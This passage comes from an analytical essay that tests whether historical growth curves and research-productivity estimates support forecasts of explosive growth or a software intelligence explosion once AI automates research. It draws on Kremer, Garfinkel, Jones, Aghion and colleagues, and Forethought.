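If nothing replaces the lost link, there is little reason to expect the world to follow the hyperbola. Roodman thinks it would then be reasonable to expect world growth of 2.5% a year or less, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible as population growth slows. Hanson's description implies faster growth. Without another jump, the industrial mode continues, at 4.7% a year if output doubles every 15 years, or nearly 12% if it doubles every 6.3 years.

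If AI restores the link, Davidson expects growth to accelerate again, provided that AI systems can replace people well enough in both production and research. But the acceleration cannot begin before such systems exist, and a curve fitted to past output cannot show when they will. It would be circular to argue that advanced AI must arrive by 2043 because growth will reach 30% by then and only AI could cause that. B might also no longer be 0.55, since companies can copy an AI system far faster than people can raise a child, and running an AI system costs a different amount.

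Suppose a new mechanism does start when growth is 3%. On a hyperbola with B of 0.55, growth takes about 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, and seven or eight more to reach 24%. Governments would see decades of rising growth before anything dramatic happened. A Hanson-style jump could give them almost no warning. If a new sector started at a thousandth of the economy and doubled every two weeks, it would be about 3% as large as the rest of the economy after ten weeks and equally large after twenty.

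Most economists expect neither. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per head would average below 5% a year until 2100. The experts saw growth rates for the twentieth century only, and the survey questions did not mention advanced AI. Davidson thinks explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

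## Where the historical fits fail

A forecast that extends the history of growth to an economy run by machines can go wrong in four ways. The figures for ancient times may be wrong. The curve fitted to the figures may have the wrong shape. The curve may have been right until the mechanism behind it stopped. And if machines restart that mechanism, it may be stronger or weaker than it was when people drove it. Critics of the hyperbola often raise all four problems together, although they have quite different consequences for a forecast about AI.

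### Where the ancient figures come from

Ancient world output is population multiplied by output per head, and nobody recorded either. For population, most economists rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas, De Long took his from Kremer, and Hanson took his from De Long.

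*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) explains how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. They sometimes worked backwards from a country's first census. Where they had no evidence, they often gave similar places the same growth rate, and 35% of countries share a single figure for growth between AD 1 and 1000. Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. The atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BC, though the records consist of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have judged how many people a given kind of economy could support, so some of their population figures depend on their opinions about the economy.

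Their figure for AD 1, about 100 million below the figure for AD 1000, matters most here. They defended it because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted, so using it to test whether growth was exponential is circular.

The published estimates mostly agree, but De Long (1998) notes in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* that this does not make them correct. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared six population datasets and found that most were older estimates with small changes, so few if any are independent. (For the time before 10,000 BC, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on how densely gorillas live today.) Close agreement is therefore at least as likely to come from copying as from good data, though Nielsen, whose three hyperbolas appeared in an earlier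 section, treats agreement to within 10% as a sign of exceptionally good data.

Whether growth appears to speed up or slow down can depend on a single early population figure. The table starts from Kremer's series (4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500) and changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | Yearly growth before that date | Yearly growth after it |
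|---|---|---|
| 5 million in 5000 BC (Kremer) | 0.004% from 10,000 BC | 0.071% until AD 1 |
| 40 million in 5000 BC | 0.046% from 10,000 BC | 0.029% until AD 1 |
| 170 million in AD 1 (Kremer) | 0.037% from 10,000 BC | 0.061% until 1500 |
| 300 million in AD 1 | 0.043% from 10,000 BC | 0.023% until 1500 |

Both alternatives have a basis in published estimates. De Long mentions one scholar whose estimate for 5000 BC is about eight times everyone else's, and the U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates for AD 1 that range from 170 million to 400 million. If the population in AD 1 was at least about 231 million, which is 36% above Kremer's figure, the acceleration after that year disappears. HYDE, the database that Newberry considers the best available, gives an uncertainty of 75% for AD 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC, and even those ranges are based partly on its compilers' judgement.

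Early estimates of output per head depend on a further assumption. The economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated output per head from 1820 onwards. De Long compared those estimates with population growth up to the Second World War and found that one extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more output per head, in 1990 dollars. He then used this relationship to infer ancient income from ancient population growth. This works only if income controlled population growth, as Malthus thought. That is also a premise of Kremer's model, so a hyperbola that fits the resulting series is weak evidence for the model.

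In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long acknowledges that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring from slow population growth that people lived close to subsistence. Skeletons support his inference that incomes were low, since men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today. But heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. In his series without an adjustment for new kinds of goods, output per head rises only from $344 in 10,000 BC to $512 in 1500, while population rises about a hundredfold, so nearly all the growth in output over that period comes from the population estimates.

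Poor data make the predicted date of a singularity less certain, but do not move it earlier or later. With growth at 3% a year, the singularity is 67 years away if B is 0.5 and 133 years away if B is 0.25, and it never comes if B is 0. If the ancient record is not good enough to distinguish between these values, anyone forecasting the effects of AI has to choose one on other grounds.

### One break or a long acceleration

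Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, makes the fullest case against the smooth curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution but disputes that it had already been rising for thousands of years. He thinks a long period of slow growth followed by one break fits the record at least as well.

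Fitting a curve to the whole record cannot settle whether growth accelerated gradually or jumped. Garfinkel imagines a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% afterwards. Its growth rate jumps only once, but the estimate of B is still clearly above zero, because the population was small when growth was slow and large when growth was fast.

Garfinkel therefore looked at the earlier data alone. He started in 10,000 BC, added one date at a time, and could not distinguish B from zero until about 1750, although it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer's population figures rise about 150-fold over that time, so the growth rate could have fallen by nearly two thirds or risen twelvefold. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B came out above zero for most of the period. But this result was mostly due to the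 interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC and disappeared without it. By his account, all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

The same poor data weaken Garfinkel's result. If the population estimate for some date is too high, the growth that follows looks too slow, so a large population gets paired with slow growth. Random errors therefore push B down and could hide real hyperbolic growth.

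Garfinkel also looked at evidence from outside the atlas. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population by counting the bones, charcoal and other remains radiocarbon-dated to each period, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. In many regions the counts rise sharply around the time when intensive farming seems to have begun, then stay flat or even decline. This looks more like separate bursts of growth than steady acceleration. However, farmers and foragers leave different things behind, and Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for this question.

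Garfinkel bases much of his view on economic history. He says most prominent economic historians think the way economies grow changed during the industrial revolution. If the number of inventors were what mattered, China should have been a likelier place than Britain for that change to begin, since it was about as advanced and had something like thirty times as many people. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model overstates the importance of invention before 1800. Much of China's growth came from new crops and newly cleared land. Nearly all the energy in preindustrial economies came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, so output per worker had a soft limit until coal removed it.

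Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that much of it tests the wrong hypothesis. Kremer's B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so the important question is whether B exceeds 0. Garfinkel agreed. He had started by testing for a B of 1 and had only partly revised the essay, in part because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to distinguish values of B closer together than 0 and 1. He added that if the data from 5000 BC to 1700 were accurate, an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against the hyperbola. His own range for the years up to 1700 ends at about 0.5, so his regression cannot clearly rule out either side.

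Roodman is right about the hypothesis, but a B above 0 estimated from the whole record is not enough, because Garfinkel's imaginary population with one jump also gives a B above 0. Roodman answers that fitting a smooth curve to a sudden jump leaves errors that bunch together, and that Kremer checked his errors for such patterns. But Roodman's own model leaves bunched errors around the industrial revolution and again since 1990. He concedes that bursts of growth may be more than noise, and puts significant weight on the possibility that they are all in the past.

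The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends continuous acceleration in the same discussion. He accepts that the population figures between AD 1 and 1500 are mostly unusable, but says that discarding them mainly returns people to what they believed before. He thinks a smooth curve is the better starting point because it has fewer parameters to adjust than a series of separate growth rates, and because growth rose over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better. He considers a few hundred years' head start for Britain over China too small to matter on a scale of ten thousand years. Garfinkel replies that a single transition could easily take a few centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in the centuries after 1500.

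The wording "at least as well" seems to give Garfinkel's claim the right strength. The preindustrial data provide almost no evidence for a hyperbola, but they don't rule out one with a B of 0.3.

If the smooth curve is wrong, there is no trend to extrapolate to a date such as 2047. Garfinkel still thinks the chance of at least one more acceleration is above 50%, given the two past jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, though lower than the hyperbola implies.

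Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the hyperbola in a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks how much of his argument would survive without it. First, the theoretical case that automated research would speed up growth does not depend on the past fit, so it would lose some support but still stand. Second, he answers people who say that explosive growth would break a long pattern of constant growth. There was no such pattern, whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps. Third, Hanson's growth modes lead to a similar forecast. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years, twenty doublings would take forty years and multiply output about a millionfold. The first two points seem right. The third is the weakest, because it assumes that a next mode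 will come and bases its timing and speed on two earlier jumps.

### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Data from the twentieth century are far better, and in 1995 Charles Jones used them for a test that no ancient series allows. In Romer's 1990 model, as in Kremer's simple one, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people who produce ideas. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If technology was growing 2% a year in 1950, these models imply that it should have been growing 10% a year by 1987, but growth did not rise at all. Jones found much the same in France, West Germany and Japan.

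Duplicated work alone cannot explain the result. With λ = 0.5, five times as many researchers would still make technology grow 2.2 times as fast. As long as β is 0, any increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate.

Jones repaired the model by letting research get harder. Dividing the research production function by A gives

growth rate of technology = δ L^λ / A^β

More researchers raise the top of the fraction, and better technology raises the bottom. Growth stays constant when the two rise at the same pace, which happens when

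growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research labour

American research employment grew about 4.4% a year between 1950 and 1987. If technology grew 2% a year, r was about 0.46. Technology roughly doubled over those 37 years, and it took five times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. With no duplicated work, β would be about 2.2. These numbers are rough because American companies also use ideas from abroad and the growth rate was not perfectly steady.

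In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth forever, whereas Jones's model requires the number of researchers to keep rising. Better technology used to make populations grow, which supplied the extra people, but it has not done so since the demographic transition.

The hyperbola could have been correct for as long as that link lasted, so losing the link is a different failure from choosing the wrong curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates De Long's output series from different periods. Extrapolating from 1300 to 1950 gives a singularity in the later twentieth century, but the acceleration then slowed and has reversed over the last fifty years.

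If extra output no longer produced extra researchers in the last few decades, steady growth in that period is weak evidence about how AI will affect growth. Forecasters then have to estimate when machines will begin to supply research labour, and they have to start their forecasts from the growth rate at that time.

### Numbers from people, applied to machines

If machines do restart the loop, a historical value of B may not give the right date for the singularity, because B depends on how quickly research gets harder and on how much extra research labour each improvement in technology supplies. Estimates differ widely even for human research. Kremer's r was 2, whereas Jones's count of researchers gives about 0.46. If λ is 1 and β is 2.2, B in Kremer's Malthusian model is 0.27. With growth at 3% a year, the singularity is then about 125 years away, compared with 33 years if B is 1. If β is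 3, B is 0 and there is no singularity. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when fitted to more recent data.

The supply of research labour makes an even larger difference, and can reverse the result even when research is equally difficult. In Kremer's Malthusian case, growth accelerates if r is above one third, so an r of 0.46 would be enough. If doubling the technology only doubles the research labour that machines supply, the threshold is 1, and progress would slow down with the same r.

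There is also no reason to expect an r of 0.46 in AI research. That number describes all the technology in the American economy, and the difficulty of improving AI software may rise faster or more slowly. B for machines could therefore be higher or lower than the historical 0.55. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI research gets harder and how much more research the machines can do after each improvement.

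## What changes when machines replace researchers

Forecasts of AI-driven growth often begin with an argument from history. According to Davidson, labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose over the last 10,000 years, until richer people began having fewer children. Open Philanthropy's summary of that work suggests that AI systems could restore the old loop by taking the place of the extra people. Similarly, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) raises the possibility that AI could "rekindle" the increasing returns that made growth accelerate in the past. In steps, the argument is:

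1. Past growth accelerated because more people had more ideas, and more ideas supported more people.
2. The acceleration ended because extra output stopped producing extra people.
3. Machines can do research.
4. Better technology yields more machine researchers.
5. Growth can therefore accelerate again.

### Which steps depend on the historical fits

Only the claim about past acceleration depends on the fitted curves. If Garfinkel is right that growth rose in a few separate jumps, the argument loses its historical precedent. But even if past growth fit a hyperbola perfectly, that would not show that machines can restart the acceleration, because r may have to be above 1 for machine researchers, whereas an r of about one third was enough in Kremer's Malthusian model.

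The explanation of why growth stopped accelerating rests on twentieth-century data, which are much better than earlier data. Jones took them as a sign that ideas get harder to find, so that growth needs ever more researchers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe a rival explanation, in which research has to proceed in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Adding researchers then raises growth towards a ceiling but never above it. If rich economies are already close to that ceiling, machine researchers would add very little. In the research production function, λ and β would both be near zero, and estimates of their ratio alone cannot rule this out.

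This seems a more serious problem for the argument than bad population figures for 5000 BC, since it would stop machine researchers as well as human ones. Trammell and Korinek reply that the ceiling might rise, because AI systems may be better than groups of people at dividing up research. They admit that so far we can only speculate about how much.

Growth data cannot show whether machines can do research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at AI companies, but research also involves choosing what to try and judging the results. Trammell and Korinek cite a comparison of 11 groups of occupations in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Exposure here means that a language model could speed up many of their tasks, which is much less than doing the whole job.

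When AI systems do research, improvements in AI software can directly increase the number of researchers. If someone finds a way to run an AI system on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed to run image-recognition systems of a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. A better aircraft engine can increase the number of machine researchers only indirectly, by raising economic output that then pays for more chips.

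Even if all of this holds, growth might not accelerate, because research may get harder faster than the machine researchers multiply. The historical argument does not rule this out. The missing step is easiest to see in AI software, because the feedback loop there can run without new hardware.

### Software research with a fixed stock of compute

Suppose that AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software, while the stock of compute, C, stays the same. If S is software efficiency, then

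AI labour = C × S

With a million chips and two automated researchers per chip, there are two million researchers. If S doubles, there are four million. The research production function for software is

dS/dt = δ L^λ S^(1−β)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord substitutes AI labour for L, which gives

dS/dt = δ (C × S)^λ S^(1−β) = δ C^λ S^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by S gives

growth rate of S = δ C^λ S^(λ−β)

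The acceleration exponent B is therefore λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

Without AI labour, L is a fixed number of people and the growth rate is δ L^λ S^(−β). This rate can rise only if β is below 0, meaning each improvement makes the next easier to find. Replacing the people with AI adds λ to the exponent on S, so software progress can accelerate even though research keeps getting harder.

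The table shows how much difference this makes. In every case λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months.

| Who does the research | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Months until S is 32 times higher | Months until S is about 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8 (r = 1.25) | 13% shorter | 46 | 70 |
| AI | 1 (r = 1) | the same | 60 | 120 |
| AI | 1.25 (r = 0.8) | 19% longer | 87 | 295 |
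| A fixed human staff | 0.8 | 74% longer | 243 | about 4,100 |

With AI doing the research and β at 0.8, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, the second 10.4 and the third 9.1, and the whole infinite series would take about 93 months. The first five doublings take half of that time. Software efficiency must eventually reach a limit, so the later doublings will not happen. With the same β and a fixed human staff, a thousandfold improvement, about ten doublings, takes more than three centuries.

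The accelerating and slowing cases look much alike at first. The second doubling takes 10.4 months if β is 0.8 and 14.3 months if it is 1.25, a difference that could easily be missed with a rough measure of software efficiency. Ten doublings take under six years in the accelerating case and nearly 25 years in the slowing case.

r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and all of them together take 179 months instead of 93. A forecaster who knows r but not λ can therefore tell whether the growth rate will rise or fall, but not when a singularity would come.

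Extra compute makes each doubling faster but doesn't change whether successive doublings get longer or shorter. With λ at 1, doubling C halves every doubling time, so the 93 months become 46. If β is 1.25, the doublings also take half as long, but each still takes 19% longer than the one before.

Steadily growing compute has a larger effect. If r is below 1, software efficiency eventually grows at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of compute. With r at 0.8 and compute growing 20% a year, software efficiency grows 80% a year. If a human research staff grew 20% a year instead, it would grow only 16% a year. So AI labour can make progress much faster even when the loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. Trammell and Korinek find a smaller effect of the same kind for the whole economy. They use an estimate of r of about one third, at which automating research raises long-run technological growth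 from a third to half of the population growth rate.

None of these calculations includes the jump in research labour when automation first becomes possible. Forethought guesses that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two because AI would supply far more labour than the human researchers it replaced. Progress could speed up sharply at that point and then slow down. In Forethought's example, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so an r below 1 would give a government little reason for relief.

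### Automated research in an economic model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the growth economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out the conditions under which automated research would produce a singularity, well before there was much practical evidence about AI research. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, machines do the research and people still produce all the goods. The economy builds these machines out of its output, so their number can grow.

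Once machines can do every research task, technology follows

dA/dt = K A^φ

where K is the stock of machines and φ is 1 − β in the notation used so far. λ is 1. The number of workers is fixed, so output rises in proportion to technology, and part of the output goes into building more machines. If the stock of machines always kept pace with technology, the equation would become dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which is hyperbolic with B equal to φ. In fact the machines lag behind, because it takes time to build them. Aghion and colleagues prove that the growth rate of technology nevertheless rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2), which is enough for a singularity. The condition is therefore that φ is above 0, or β below 1.

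When λ is 1, this condition is again r > 1, although compute is fixed in the software model and machines accumulate in this one. The threshold is the same because doubling technology leads to twice as much research labour in both models. Better software doubles the labour from existing chips in the software model, while higher output pays for twice as many machines in this one. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition for any λ.

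Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, as it would if it doubled every ten years. They point out that writers who predict a date for "the singularity" do not all mean the same type. Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 appears to mark the start of a Type I explosion, so his prediction does not require output to become infinite that year.

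The result also depends on machines being able to do all of the research. If people still do some essential tasks, and extra work on the other tasks can't easily make up for them, human labour limits the pace and there is no singularity. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is exactly 1, however, automating half the tasks in both research and production can be enough for a singularity, provided that β is 0.5.

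Aghion and colleagues consider a model of self-improving AI in which intelligence follows dA/dt = A^(1+ω) and explodes if ω is above 0. They do not say what determines ω. In the software model with fixed compute, ω equals λ − β, so researchers can try to measure whether the condition holds.

They also argue that AI could remove companies' incentive to pay for innovation, however easy or hard research is. Companies pay for innovation because they expect to profit from a new product until a better one displaces it. In one of their models, each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that needs people. If AI makes innovations follow each other almost immediately, no company has time to earn back the cost of the human step, so companies stop paying for it and growth fades. Trammell and Korinek add that many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research,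 yet do not produce explosive growth. The objection seems weaker for a company that improves its own AI researchers, because it benefits from each improvement straight away, even if a competitor soon sells something better.

### How machine researchers differ from a growing population

In the equations so far, a machine researcher is interchangeable with a human one. But machines would differ from humans in ways that could change the supply of research labour and the values of λ and β.

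The most obvious difference is that a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has chips to run it on, while a new person needs decades of upbringing and education before doing any research. Training a system also takes far more compute than running one copy. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading system in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies.

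Trammell and Korinek make a similar calculation for the whole world. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second and assume that AI software is as capable and efficient as the brain. The Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

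Both figures count copies, and each copy may do very little. Forethought gives the example of a system that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. The first systems to automate AI research may well be like this, since AI developers can improve performance by letting a system think for longer. Later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed, so it is much more certain that the number of useful researchers would grow than how many there would be at first.

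A company can also use a gain in efficiency to make its existing copies think faster. With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.41 times as much progress. The same team thinking twice as fast could make twice as much, since the division of work stays the same. If all efficiency gains went into speed, λ would in effect be 1. However, faster thinking does not shorten experiments or training runs.

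Another difference is the quality of the added researchers. When a country expands its research workforce, it probably has to hire less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that corrects for this and finds an r of about three fifths instead of one third, still below 1. An AI company can avoid the problem by running more copies of its best system, and when it trains a better one, it can replace the whole workforce at once. But identical copies may have the same idea or overlook the same mistake, which would make duplication of work worse.

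Machines may also keep up more easily with what others have discovered. Ideas could be getting harder to find because scientists have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, or because the easy discoveries have already been made. An AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person would have less trouble with the learning, but it could not bring back the easy discoveries. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. Machines could therefore have a lower β than people, but by an unknown amount, because data on human research do not separate the two causes.

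Finally, automated researchers run on the same chips that a company needs to run experiments, train new systems and serve customers, whereas human researchers leave those chips free while they think. The supply of AI labour in the software model is therefore an upper limit, which a company could reach only by giving all its compute to automated researchers and none to their experiments.

### More researchers or better ones

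In the software model, S rises only when the same compute can do more of the same work. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because it produces ever more researchers of the same ability. Forethought tries to make S count gains in ability too. It treats S as having doubled when a new system raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

The conversion is reasonable for work that both the old and new systems can do. If the new system finishes a task in half the time on the same chips, S has doubled. If it takes half the time but needs four times as many chips, S has halved, and the company would do better to run more copies of the old system. The conversion fails for a task that the old system always gets wrong, because running more copies of it never produces a success. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford therefore applies to machines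 too.

AI developers seem to value better systems more than cheaper ones. Forethought observes that they generally get more excited about improvements like GPT-4, which was more capable than GPT-3.5, than about ones like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly cheaper. A company can also use efficiency gains to train a larger, more capable system for the same cost. That system usually needs more compute to run, so the company can run fewer copies as researchers, but each may be able to solve harder problems.

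For this reason, Ord regards the labour explosion as a rough lower bound. An automated laboratory could always work on efficiency alone, so it would presumably work on intelligence as well only if it expected to do better that way. An r above 1 for efficiency is therefore stronger evidence for an explosion than it first appears. An r below 1 would be less conclusive, since better researchers might still speed up progress even if extra copies of the old ones could not.

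## How quickly research gets harder

Few data sets allow separate estimates of λ and β, but their ratio, r, is easier to estimate. The usual shortcut, when growth is steady, is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This is how Jones's American figures gave an r of about 0.46.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or 21.5 times in all. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold over the same years, which is 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

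The shortcut assumes steady growth. If research effort suddenly starts growing faster, technology takes time to catch up, and until it does the ratio understates r. Under the research production function, most of the catching up takes roughly 1 / (λ × growth rate of effort) years. With λ at 1, that is 25 years if effort grows 4% a year, as it did in American research, and less than one year if effort triples every year. The assumption is therefore easier to meet for AI than for American research, although it would fail if automation suddenly multiplied the research effort.

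### Chips and the whole economy

The chip figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which covers the American economy as a whole and several narrower fields, including chips, crops and medicine. The paper divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divides growth by that number to get growth per researcher. For the economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold.

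They estimated β by comparing that fall with the rise in technology over the same period. β is about 3.1 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for chips, so r is about 0.32 and 5 respectively. They set λ to 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ and β are both lower, but r is the same. With these values, keeping growth at the same rate takes 8.6 times as many researchers after each doubling of the economy's technology, but only 15% more after each doubling of chip density.

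The economy and chip research look much more alike when the rise in difficulty is measured per year. The economy needs to double its research effort about every 13 years to sustain its growth, and chip research has needed a doubling about every 10, so chip research has, if anything, been getting harder faster. But chips improved so much in each decade that each doubling of the technology added little difficulty. A feedback loop depends on the difficulty added per doubling, because each doubling of technology supplies the additional machine researchers.

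Both numbers are less certain than they look. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that nobody observes total factor productivity. Economists infer it from the growth that labour and capital do not explain, so the answer depends on what else they put in the model. If some growth came from moving people into jobs that suited them better, ideas contributed less, and the economy's r is below 0.32. The choice of fields matters too. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not work out whose research to count because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it. They reported the fields where they trusted the match between research and results, and those may not be typical.

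The value of r also depends on the units used to measure progress. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness rose only with the square root of density, it would have doubled half as often, and r would be 2.5. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which steadily growing effort eventually produces steady exponential growth. That rules out some scales, such as the logarithm of density, but density and its square root both meet this condition. Comparisons of r across fields are therefore less precise than they appear.

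For chips, r is high enough that it would stay above 1 even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Forethought cites earlier work by Davidson that put r at about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, with a warning that both may be too high. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from 5, cuts it to 3 because people's thinking is only part of what chip research needs, doubles it because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, and then lowers it to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out. Even without the doubling, r would be well above 1. But better chip designs don't help a company until someone manufactures the chips, so a loop that runs on existing hardware depends on r for software.

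### Estimates for software

Chess programs provide the best data. Stockfish, a free chess engine, improved frequently between 2013 and 2024, and anyone can run an old and a new version to measure how much less computing time the new one needs to play equally well. Erdil and colleagues used that record and sparser data from other kinds of software. The table gives their central estimates of r, which Forethought compiled.

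| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are between 0.8 and 1.6, so r seems to be much closer to 1 for software than for chips or the economy. The individual estimates are imprecise, though. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

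Chess has the best data of any field and the lowest r, but it may not be a good guide to frontier AI. Progress on Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and most of the research behind neural networks had nothing to do with chess. The estimate of r also depends on which researchers one counts. The number working on the leading engines can grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs, because it starts lower, and faster growth in effort means a lower r.

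*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended the approach to language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates were above 1 for image recognition and reinforcement learning and higher still for language models, but the ranges around them were wide and overlapped heavily.

Forethought first adjusts figures like these upwards, because most of them measure only the fall in the computing power needed to train a system. Companies have also found ways to improve systems after training and to run them faster. These gains multiply together, which might double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing.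 Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate Forethought also reports, make similar adjustments in both directions and get 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The two doublings are judgements, and they matter more than any of the measurements. Applied in full to image recognition, they would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. As a broad check, Forethought compares the typical algorithm in computer science, which became 28% more efficient per year, with the number of programmers, which grew about 7% per year, and gets an r of 4. It rightly advises treating this figure very cautiously, because nearly half of the families of algorithms in the underlying study hardly improved at all, so their r was far below 4.

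### Who or what did the research

Dividing by the growth in research effort requires a measure of that effort, and for software the data are often not good enough to identify one. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimal test: a measure of effort should explain progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference at all (λ = 0). In many cases no available measure passes. Research could still be driving progress in these cases, because a smooth rise in efficiency looks much the same whether a growing number of researchers caused it or something else that was growing at the time.

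Earlier estimates may attribute to researchers some progress that came from compute. AI companies bought chips even faster than they hired people, and researchers used the chips to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill note that earlier estimates imply a λ above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, but it is roughly what we would expect if the estimated effect of researchers includes the effect of the chips.

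Ho and Whitfill's second estimate counts both, using OpenAI's hiring and spending since late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, staff grew 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. As continuous growth rates (the natural logarithms of those multiples), these are 1.1, 0.85 and 1.3. To combine staff and compute, they weight each by its share of research spending, on the reasoning that a company that spends its money sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute at about two thirds, so

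growth rate of research effort = 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Leaving out compute gives an r of 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.29, which is above the threshold of 1, while including it gives an r slightly below 1 for the same company and period. The exact share of compute hardly matters, since any share between 59% and 75% gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. Leaving out compute biases r upward because compute grew faster than staff. If both had grown at the same rate, leaving it out would not have changed r.

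The r of 0.96 applies when researchers and compute double together. If compute is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles only the AI labour, which is about a third of the research effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut all their estimates to a third of their original values, assuming that labour can partly make up for missing compute, and every estimate falls below 1. The 0.96 becomes 0.32, which happens to be the figure for the whole economy. This reduction may be too large, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments over time.

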